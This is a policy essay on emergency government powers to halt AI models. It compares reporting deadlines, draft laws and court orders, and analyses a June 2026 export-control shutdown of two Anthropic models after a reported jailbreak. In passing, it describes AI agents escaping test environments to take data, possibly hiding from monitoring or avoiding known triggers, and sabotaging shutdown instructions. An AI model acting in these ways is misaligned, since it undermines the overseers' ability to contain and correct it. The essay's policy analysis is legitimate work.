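The US government acted much faster in 1976, against a swine flu epidemic that never came. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs its decisions from interviews and official files. Joseph Califano, the health secretary who inherited the vaccination programme, requested the study. In January, flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one of them died after an overnight hike. On 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in samples from four recruits, including the dead man. Experts thought a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people.

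Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. Investigators looked for it around the camp, at other army bases and abroad, but by March they had found no other outbreak that had spread between people. When CDC's advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody gave a number aloud.

CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo recommending a programme to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. He called the choice "go or no go". Vaccine makers grew the virus in eggs and had about two weeks to secure enough of them. On 15 March, Califano's predecessor told the White House budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", presenting an unlikely event as a forecast. President Ford announced the programme on 24 March.

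Vaccinations began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December because vaccinated people seemed more likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The vaccine's estimated risk of causing the syndrome was about 1 in 105,000, and its risk of causing death was about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would lead to about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The swine flu epidemic that the vaccine was meant to prevent did not occur.

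Officials had nine months to reconsider, but they had made that difficult from the start. In March, Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Ford's announcement gave no conditions for changing course. His health officials kept telling him that a pandemic was possible but that its probability was unknown, and months without a new case were consistent with that advice. Refusing at the outset had also seemed politically impossible, because Sencer's memo, which one participant called "a gun to our head", would probably have leaked.

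The book's final chapter, *Reflections*, argues that officials should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. Making it had a tight deadline because of the eggs, but injecting it did not. The rule for acting on uncertain evidence supports that view. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that would cause a loss of 100. If missing the egg deadline would make half of that loss unavoidable, and making unneeded vaccine would mean a loss of 1, the government should order the vaccine, because 10 percent of 50 (5) is more than 90 percent of 1 (0.9). If waiting for a second outbreak would make only a tenth of the loss unavoidable, and needless vaccination would mean a loss of 2, the government should wait before injecting anyone, because 10 percent of 10 (1) is less than 90 percent of 2 (1.8). These values are invented, but officials could have made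 and published similar estimates.

Sencer had a serious reason for not waiting, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers could carry flu across the country in less time than that. Some state officials who doubted the programme later claimed they could have planned and completed vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak, which may have been optimistic. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have announced in advance what would trigger vaccinations, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. States would then have had a reason to prepare.

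### Growth and fear in AI incidents

In most of these outbreaks, and in the Hugging Face incident, late detection and late reporting caused more delay than official decisions did. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a 24-hour reporting deadline. Such a deadline starts only once the developer has discovered an incident, and a company that fears a shutdown may be slow to decide that it has discovered one. Early reports would probably be more common if they did not commit anyone to drastic action.

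An incident's growth rate is a better guide to how quickly officials must act than how frightening it is. Swine flu terrified officials in 1976 because of the 1918 pandemic, but nobody found it spreading beyond the army base where it broke out. If an AI agent has broken out of a test, officials could ask how many machines or accounts it controls now and how many it controlled six hours ago. A stable number would give them some time to check the facts, even if the model is extremely capable. But the count could be badly wrong, as Britain's Covid case numbers were in March 2020, and an agent might deliberately hide.

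The comparison with disease fails when software spreads much faster than a biological virus. If an AI system doubled its copies every six hours, there would be 4,096 times as many after the three days that the health regulations allow. The Slammer worm spread far faster than that. But software can be much easier to stop. A developer can halt every copy on its own machines at once, while Covid-19 restrictions required millions of people to stay at home for weeks. Halting one agent by mistake would also do far less harm than an unnecessary lockdown.

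## Which actions need speed and who can take them

A government can respond to an AI incident in many ways, from phoning a cloud company to passing a new law. Only some of these actions must happen within hours to be useful, and companies control most of those.

### Containment, investigation and remediation

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to handling computer security incidents, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding, for example by cutting an infected computer off from the network. Investigation establishes what happened, how and why. Remediation repairs the damage and closes the weakness, and for a government it also includes compensating victims and punishing offenders. When NIST published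 the previous edition in 2012, organisations usually finished responding within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

These phases can conflict. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the only record of what an intruder or an AI agent was doing. Operators can often avoid this loss by disconnecting the machine from the network, then copying its memory before they turn it off.

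Containment can also alert an intruder. Suppose someone has stolen ten passwords and the defenders know about three. If the defenders cancel those three, the intruder learns that someone is watching and still has seven that work. Nelson and colleagues advise weighing a quick recovery against the benefits of observing the attacker. Some defenders steer intruders into an isolated system to watch them, but the guide warns that an attacker could use the delay to break into other systems. Watching is probably a worse idea with an AI agent, which can do far more in a day than a human intruder.

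Repairing a system too early can leave the cause of the incident in place. OpenAI's repairs in July 2026 failed to keep its agents off the internet, and a longer investigation might have shown that the repairs were not enough.

The guide also recommends considering how long each containment measure should last. An emergency workaround might last hours and a temporary one two weeks, while other measures are permanent. Officials could similarly set time limits on their orders.

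### How quickly each action loses its value

The table gives rough estimates for 15 actions, based mostly on the incidents and crises described so far. The last column corresponds to C in the rule for acting on uncertain evidence.

| Action | Phase | When it loses much of its value | Who can take it | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a model | Containment | Minutes to hours | Developer | Low for a research model, high for one that hospitals use |
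| Cutting off a data transfer | Containment | Minutes to hours | Developer, cloud company | Low |
| Revoking credentials | Containment | Minutes to hours | Whoever issued them | Low |
| Suspending a rented account | Containment | Minutes to days | Cloud company | Low |
| Isolating a data centre | Containment | Minutes to hours | Its owner, network operators | High |
| Freezing stolen money | Containment | Minutes to hours | Banks, token issuers | Low |
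| Warning victims and likely targets | Containment | Hours to days | Developer, first victim, agency | Low |
| Preserving logs and memory | Investigation | At shutdown for memory, days to weeks for logs | Developer, cloud company | Very low |
| Seizing servers | Containment, investigation | Hours to weeks | Police, with a court's permission | Moderate |
| Arresting an insider | Containment, investigation | Days, or hours if the suspect is leaving | Police, courts | High for the suspect |
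| Naming the culprit | Investigation | Months | Agencies, ministers | High if the culprit is a state |
| Fixing the weakness | Remediation | Hours to weeks | Software maker, system owners | Low to moderate |
| Imposing sanctions | Remediation | Months | Government | High |
| Changing licensing rules | Remediation | Months to years | Legislature, agency | Moderate |
| Bringing criminal charges | Remediation | Years | Prosecutors, courts | High for the accused |

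Companies can take all the actions that lose their value within minutes. The main urgent steps that need the state are seizing a server and arresting someone on the way to the airport, and both usually involve a judge. The third premise of the argument for emergency power, that only the government can take or compel the necessary action, therefore holds only when a company won't act.

Isolating a data centre is the hardest case among the fast actions, because thousands of unrelated customers may depend on it. Suppose an alarm has a 20 percent chance of being true and the loss at stake is 100. If suspending one customer by mistake causes a loss of 0.1, the operator should act at once when waiting would make more than 0.4 percent of the loss at stake unavoidable. If isolating the whole building by mistake causes a loss of 10, the threshold rises to 40 percent. The operator should therefore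 suspend the one customer first, unless an intruder has taken over the systems that keep customers apart.

### How soon lawmakers expect to hear

Reporting deadlines give some idea of how fast lawmakers expect governments to act. The table compares existing laws with Ortega's proposed 24-hour deadline and three bills before the US House of Representatives: the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The last column shows when a report would have been due if the deadline had been counted from 19:50 UTC on 5 July 2026, when OpenAI opened its security incident. The agents first took data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July.

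| Law, code or proposal | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | 5 July |
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | 6 July |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | 8 July |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 8 July |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 to 15 days for other harms | 10 July |
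| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days, with a faster report if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | 12 July |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 20 July |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 20 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | 20 July |

The last column uses each law's ordinary deadline, except for the EU code, where it uses the deadline for cybersecurity breaches. It compares only the deadlines, since several of these laws would not have covered the incident. A 72-hour deadline would have given officials more than two days before the break-in, while a seven-day deadline would have fallen a day and a half after it. Lawmakers who allow 15 days are presumably thinking mainly of investigation and remediation. They set 24-hour deadlines mostly for imminent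 death or injury, when a company would probably call the police anyway.

American lawmakers seem to be getting more impatient for incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill's reporting deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. The clock starts when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report until it has finished investigating.

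Some reporting deadlines don't match what officials could do with the information. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, would give suppliers of advanced AI to the Defense Department 72 hours to report a theft of model weights and seven days to report a model's unauthorised autonomous action. A government can seldom do much once the weights have been copied, but someone may still be able to stop a model that is acting without authorisation. Swapping the two deadlines might make more sense.

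China expects reports much sooner, within one or four hours for more serious incidents, under rules in force since November 2025. A company that doesn't yet know the cause can send basic facts first and the rest later. China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI as a security risk and sorts emergencies into four grades, which help determine which level of government takes charge. Under the cybersecurity law, the State Council can approve temporary limits on communications in a region without going to court. Outsiders can't easily check how often companies meet the reporting deadlines, and a report sent within an hour may contain little that officials can use.

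The AI Incident Reporting Act is meant to make companies less afraid of reporting early. It would bar governments from using a report to regulate or punish the developer, but would let them use it to respond to a danger. The bill would also cover near misses in which only luck prevented harm. The May incident in which OpenAI's agents reached the internet might have qualified, although the bill excludes some behaviour that tests are designed to provoke.

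### The AI Kill Switch Act

Of these bills, the AI Kill Switch Act has the greatest mismatch between how quickly companies must report and how quickly the government can act. The secretary of homeland security could shut down a company's model the same day an incident occurs, but the company could lawfully take 15 days to report the incident. To act within hours, officials would have to hear about it from someone else or rely on the company to report early.

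Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

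The secretary would act through the director of CISA and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

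The bill allows an order only after a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover an AI customer service agent that closes complaints without resolving them. The list does not include a person stealing a model's weights.

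The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses). Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The government could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Lawyers might need days to settle that question. Some exemption is sensible, because companies would test less if they had to report every failure they provoked, but the bill could limit it to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

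Other parts of the bill would make a mistaken order less harmful. The secretary would have to consider requiring companies to have milder options than a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving essential services to an earlier version. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and automatic activity logs, so that stopping the model would not destroy the evidence.

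### Decisions made in advance

The fourth premise is that the government can neither make the decision in advance nor leave it to ordinary procedure. Companies already make some decisions in advance. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting internet and cloud providers contain certain attacks for customers automatically, much as stock exchanges halt trading.

A regulator could set similar rules for AI, such as requiring developers to pause any supposedly isolated test as soon as an agent reaches the internet. That rule would have paused OpenAI's tests in late May 2026, more than six weeks before the break-in. A false alarm would have delayed some research. OpenAI's new halt system could carry out such a rule in under a minute, once someone had chosen the triggers and connected them to it.

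Decisions made in advance will cover simple cases best, because a new kind of failure might not match any trigger chosen beforehand, and an agent that knew the triggers might avoid setting them off.

### Judges who can act the same day

In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered an argument much like the fourth premise. Alcohol disappears from a drunk driver's blood hour by hour, and Missouri argued that this always justified taking a blood sample without a warrant. The Court disagreed, holding that police must get a warrant if they can reasonably do so without significantly undermining the search. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roberts noted that judges in one Kansas county had returned warrants by email in under 15 minutes.

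Federal judges can approve warrants by phone. If even a short wait would result in someone destroying evidence or getting hurt, police can often act without a warrant and justify it to a judge later. Officials don't need a judge's approval to require a cloud or communications company to keep records it holds for 90 days.

A warrant lets officials search or seize something. To make a company stop doing something, they can ask for a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can grant one without hearing from the company if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the company could be heard. Such an order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the company agrees to a longer period, and the company can ask to have it lifted on two days' notice.

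Courts have already used such orders to stop software. In April 2011, the Justice Department obtained one against Coreflood, malware that criminals had spread to a very large number of computers. The order let the government replace the criminals' servers with its own and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running the program. Courts can also issue orders on weekends. President Trump signed his first travel ban on a Friday in January 2017, and a judge in Brooklyn blocked deportations under it on Saturday evening.

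Judges also ask roughly the right question. In a 1986 case, the appeals court judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that follows a hearing, only if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

Here P is the chance that the party seeking the order is right, H₁ is the irreparable harm to that party if the court denies the order, and H₂ is the irreparable harm to the other party if the court grants it. This is almost the same as the rule for acting on uncertain evidence, with H₁ in place of h × L and H₂ in place of C. Most courts weigh these factors less formally and also consider the public interest.

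A judge needs a law to apply, however, and no American statute clearly forbids running a dangerous model. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in 2026 that would supply one. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the release (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026).

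Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Both bills set the threshold for harm at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary can act before going to court.

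Getting a court order first need not take long. If officials needed 12 hours to prepare an application and get a ruling, they could have obtained an order against OpenAI's research model by 21 July, two days before the company locked down the weights. Neely points out that the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" could matter more than the delay. If the judge demanded proof that a disaster was hours away, the government would often lose even when stopping the model was sensible. Neely also warns that companies that draft their own rules tend to set a standard they can meet.

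The judge might also be a weak safeguard, because someone with no background in AI who hears only the government's side, late at night, may simply trust the agency. Even so, officials would have to put their evidence in writing and swear to it, which should discourage some bad orders.

### When a developer refuses

A discretionary government order is most justified when a developer won't stop a dangerous model. The developers in the 2026 incidents described earlier contained their models once they understood the problem. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it would not include a company that hid an incident. Developers may also be more likely to disagree honestly about whether to stop than to refuse openly. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff thought a suspicious test could continue, and a company close to finishing an expensive training run would have a strong reason to reach the same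 conclusion.

If a company ignores an official's order to shut down a system, the government needs penalties, a court or someone else who controls the machines. The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for violating an order, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The maximum fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but little more than a third of the daily revenue of one that earns $20 billion, which might accept the fine in order to finish an important project. Executives would probably worry more about the FRONTIER Act, under which a person who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

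The FRONTIER Act would also make the court's job easier than in an ordinary lawsuit. Once the government showed that a company had violated an emergency order or was about to, the judge would have to order compliance without requiring the usual proof of irreparable harm. The judge would mainly decide whether the company was obeying the order, which is much simpler than deciding whether its model is dangerous.

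The disadvantage is that a mistaken order could last for weeks. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without notice if the danger was too imminent to allow it. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could consider only constitutional objections. A judge would normally have to renew a temporary restraining order long before 45 days had passed.

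Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance for foreign intelligence immediately but must apply to a court within seven days. A similar compromise for AI would let an official halt a model within the hour but require a judge's approval within a week. A developer whose model was wrongly halted would then lose days instead of weeks.

Some developers might agree to stop but fail to do so. The Kill Switch Act would require the company to confirm that it had obeyed, and the secretary to verify this through audits, activity records or inspections. Verification would be useful even with an honest company. For example, OpenAI stopped all use of its research model on 25 July and found another version from the same family four days later. An inspector who had never seen the company's systems would be unlikely to find it faster, so the government would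 need trained people with access arranged beforehand. If the developer rented its computers, officials could also go to the cloud company, which could cut the power or the connection without the developer's help.

### When several companies must act together

A government order could also help if several companies had to stop at once. Suppose agents from five developers were exploiting the same flaw, and each developer knew its customers would move to a rival if it paused alone. All five might prefer a joint pause, but competitors who agree to withdraw their products risk breaking antitrust law. An order that applied to all five could keep them from losing customers to each other and remove the need for an agreement.

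Aviation officials did something similar on 11 September 2001. Minutes after the third hijacked plane hit the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, who was running the Federal Aviation Administration's national command centre, ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely. The order was the first of its kind, and no court or airline could have coordinated the landings in time. Nobody knows whether it prevented another attack, since three of the four hijacked planes had already crashed. Sliney improvised the order, but pilots and controllers already knew how to divert a plane.

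Neither of the main American bills is well suited to pausing several companies. The Kill Switch Act lets the secretary give orders to the company "at issue" after a covered incident, and the FRONTIER Act requires each order to identify a developer and the risk from its models. Officials who wanted five companies to pause would probably have to make a separate case against each, even if only one had reported a problem.

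## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already forced AI models offline within hours, without needing any of the bills now before Congress. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. Officials acted because they believed attackers could get past one model's safeguards and use it to break into computer systems. The order did not follow a theft of model weights or an agent's escape.

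Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a method of getting past such safeguards.

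### From a phone call to a shutdown

| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models. |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon's report reaches officials that evening. |
| Friday 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company. |
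| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control letter. |
| About 10 pm | Both models are offline worldwide. |
| Friday 26 June | The Commerce Department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again. |
| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models. |
| Wednesday 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5. |

Officials received the warning, checked it and issued the order within about a day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy first mentioned the jailbreak during a White House call about something else. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security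 Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the agency replied that Fable 5's safeguards could be removed, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The company's source said a "national security threat" was mentioned on the 1 pm call, without details. The 90-minute deadline would have expired at 2:30 pm, but the letter came almost three hours later, and the models stayed online until about 10 pm. No public account explains what officials expected to happen at 2:30. The deadline may have been meant to pressure Anthropic, though officials could still have had good reason to hurry.

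The decision may also have been less sudden than it looked. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report that Anthropic had angered officials by giving about 50 organisations access to an earlier Mythos model before telling the government. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan write that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If that is right, the government could act in a day partly because it had been thinking about the problem for weeks.

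### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would usually require. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

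Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign users in California as well as users in France, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the only safe way to comply that night was to switch the models off for everyone.

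The government seems to have wanted the models taken offline. After reading the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and said it would effectively do that. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). If so, the Commerce Department used an export law to take the models off the American market, which it did not clearly have the power to order directly.

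The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter cited possible use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It gave no evidence of this danger, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

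Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents an export lawyer's case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a leading AI model has both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face and suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign military use some factual basis.

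The main objection is that using a model over the internet is not an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department's own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

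The objectors seem to have the better argument about ordinary users, though the order fits the law more easily for Anthropic's foreign employees who could handle the model weights. No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June but dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

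### The dispute about the flaw

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the administration's account the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks argued that a flaw that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. He denied that the order was related to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

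Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

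Neither side disputes that Anthropic kept Fable 5 online after officials asked the company to withdraw it, but they disagree about whether it also refused to fix the flaw. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company never refused, and that the first call included no details it could act on. A company could reasonably be willing to fix a flaw but unwilling to withdraw a product at 90 minutes' notice, and an official who thought the flaw dangerous could just as reasonably see that as a refusal to fix it.

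The evidence published since then mostly favours Anthropic. In the two weeks after the order, the company tested eight other models on the most worrying result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one software flaw. All eight could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Several could also find the flaws Fable 5 had found. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not unlocked any ability unique to Mythos.

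Anthropic ran those tests on its own product, but some outsiders reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of line with it. Anthropic had asked her to assess the report, so she was not entirely independent. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Their letter is better evidence about the harm to defenders than about the flaw, because Moussouris acknowledged in her post for Luta Security that colleagues who shared her view had not yet read the report.

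Some evidence also supports the administration. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities, which would make the comparison with weaker models irrelevant. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both found Anthropic's first repairs inadequate. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were better than anyone else's but still not good enough for the government.

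Classified information might strengthen the government's case. On 11 June, the day Jassy called, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* reports that this happened in a controlled test, and International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no agency has publicly confirmed it. The claim would explain why officials were frightened, but it concerns what Mythos can do without Fable's safeguards and doesn't establish how much of that ability the jailbreak made available.

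Suspicion of China may also have played a part. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Such a suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The model's users already had many of the abilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block, so a jailbreak of Fable gave little reason to cut them off. If officials were really worried about who was using Mythos 5, though, they could have asked Anthropic to remove particular organisations. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had quickly done so a few weeks earlier when officials objected to a telecommunications company.

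### What the shutdown cost

Nobody has published an estimate of the total cost. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use its older models, and Fable 5 had been available for little more than three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. But Legion claimed in its lawsuit that every day without the model disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*.

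The order did more harm to people who were trying to prevent cyberattacks. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost it for at least two weeks. Parts of the NSA also lost access, according to two people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), although the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models to measure their risks when the order cut off its access, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*.

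The order may also do longer-lasting harm. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) argues that foreign customers learned from even a temporary ban not to rely on American models for anything essential. He reports that more American businesses were also discussing models they can download and run themselves, the most capable of which are Chinese. The next emergency order would not reach customers who had switched to one of these models. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) describes European politicians citing the shutdown as a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

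### Whether officials could have waited until Monday

By Friday night, Fable 5 had been public for roughly three and a half days. Waiting until Monday night would have added three more, nearly doubling the time in which someone could misuse it. It is a point in the government's favour that the time taken to decide was a large part of the total delay here, unlike in most of the incidents described earlier, where detection came late.

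Amazon's report was not public, but another group could have found the same jailbreak over the weekend and used Fable 5 to discover flaws in software that banks or hospitals rely on. The attackers would still have known about those flaws if the model had been switched off on Monday. However, if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws just as well, switching Fable 5 off on Friday would not have stopped the attackers either.

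In the rule for acting on uncertain evidence, p is therefore the chance that the jailbreak gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Some invented numbers show how much the decision depends on p. Suppose the loss at stake was 100 and the loss from needlessly shutting the models down for 18 days was 10. If p was 20 percent, officials should have acted on Friday only if waiting until Monday would have made more than 40 percent of the loss at stake unavoidable, which is hard to believe. If p was 80 percent, the threshold falls to 2.5 percent, and the order looks sensible.

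Outsiders can't choose between the two values of p without Amazon's full report, the NSA's review and whatever intelligence the government had about Chinese access, all of which remain secret. The NSA reportedly told the White House that users could remove the safeguards, but the public doesn't know whether it also checked if other models could do the same. Six days after the order, four members of the House asked the Commerce Department about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office. One of them, Ted Lieu, later sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

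Officials could probably have made the comparison over a weekend. Anthropic had already tried the task on other public models by the time it published its statement on Friday night, and government testers could have repeated the work. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it could have searched that data for signs that anyone else had used the jailbreak. Officials would therefore have learned something important by waiting, although they may not have trusted Anthropic's answers.

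A shorter order would have been easier to justify than either waiting or an indefinite shutdown. If the damage from a shutdown grows in proportion to its length, a three-day halt would have done a sixth as much damage as an 18-day one. With p at 20 percent, the threshold would then fall from 40 percent to about 7 percent. Some damage, such as the loss of foreign customers' trust, would have come with even a brief shutdown, so the real threshold would be higher. Still, officials who were unsure on Friday could have ordered a halt that ended on Monday night unless they renewed it.

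### Why restoring access took 18 days

Anthropic took the models offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, but the Commerce Department needed 18 days to lift the controls. The shutdown required a letter from one department and compliance from one company. To restore the models, Anthropic had to convince several agencies that it had solved a problem nobody had defined precisely.

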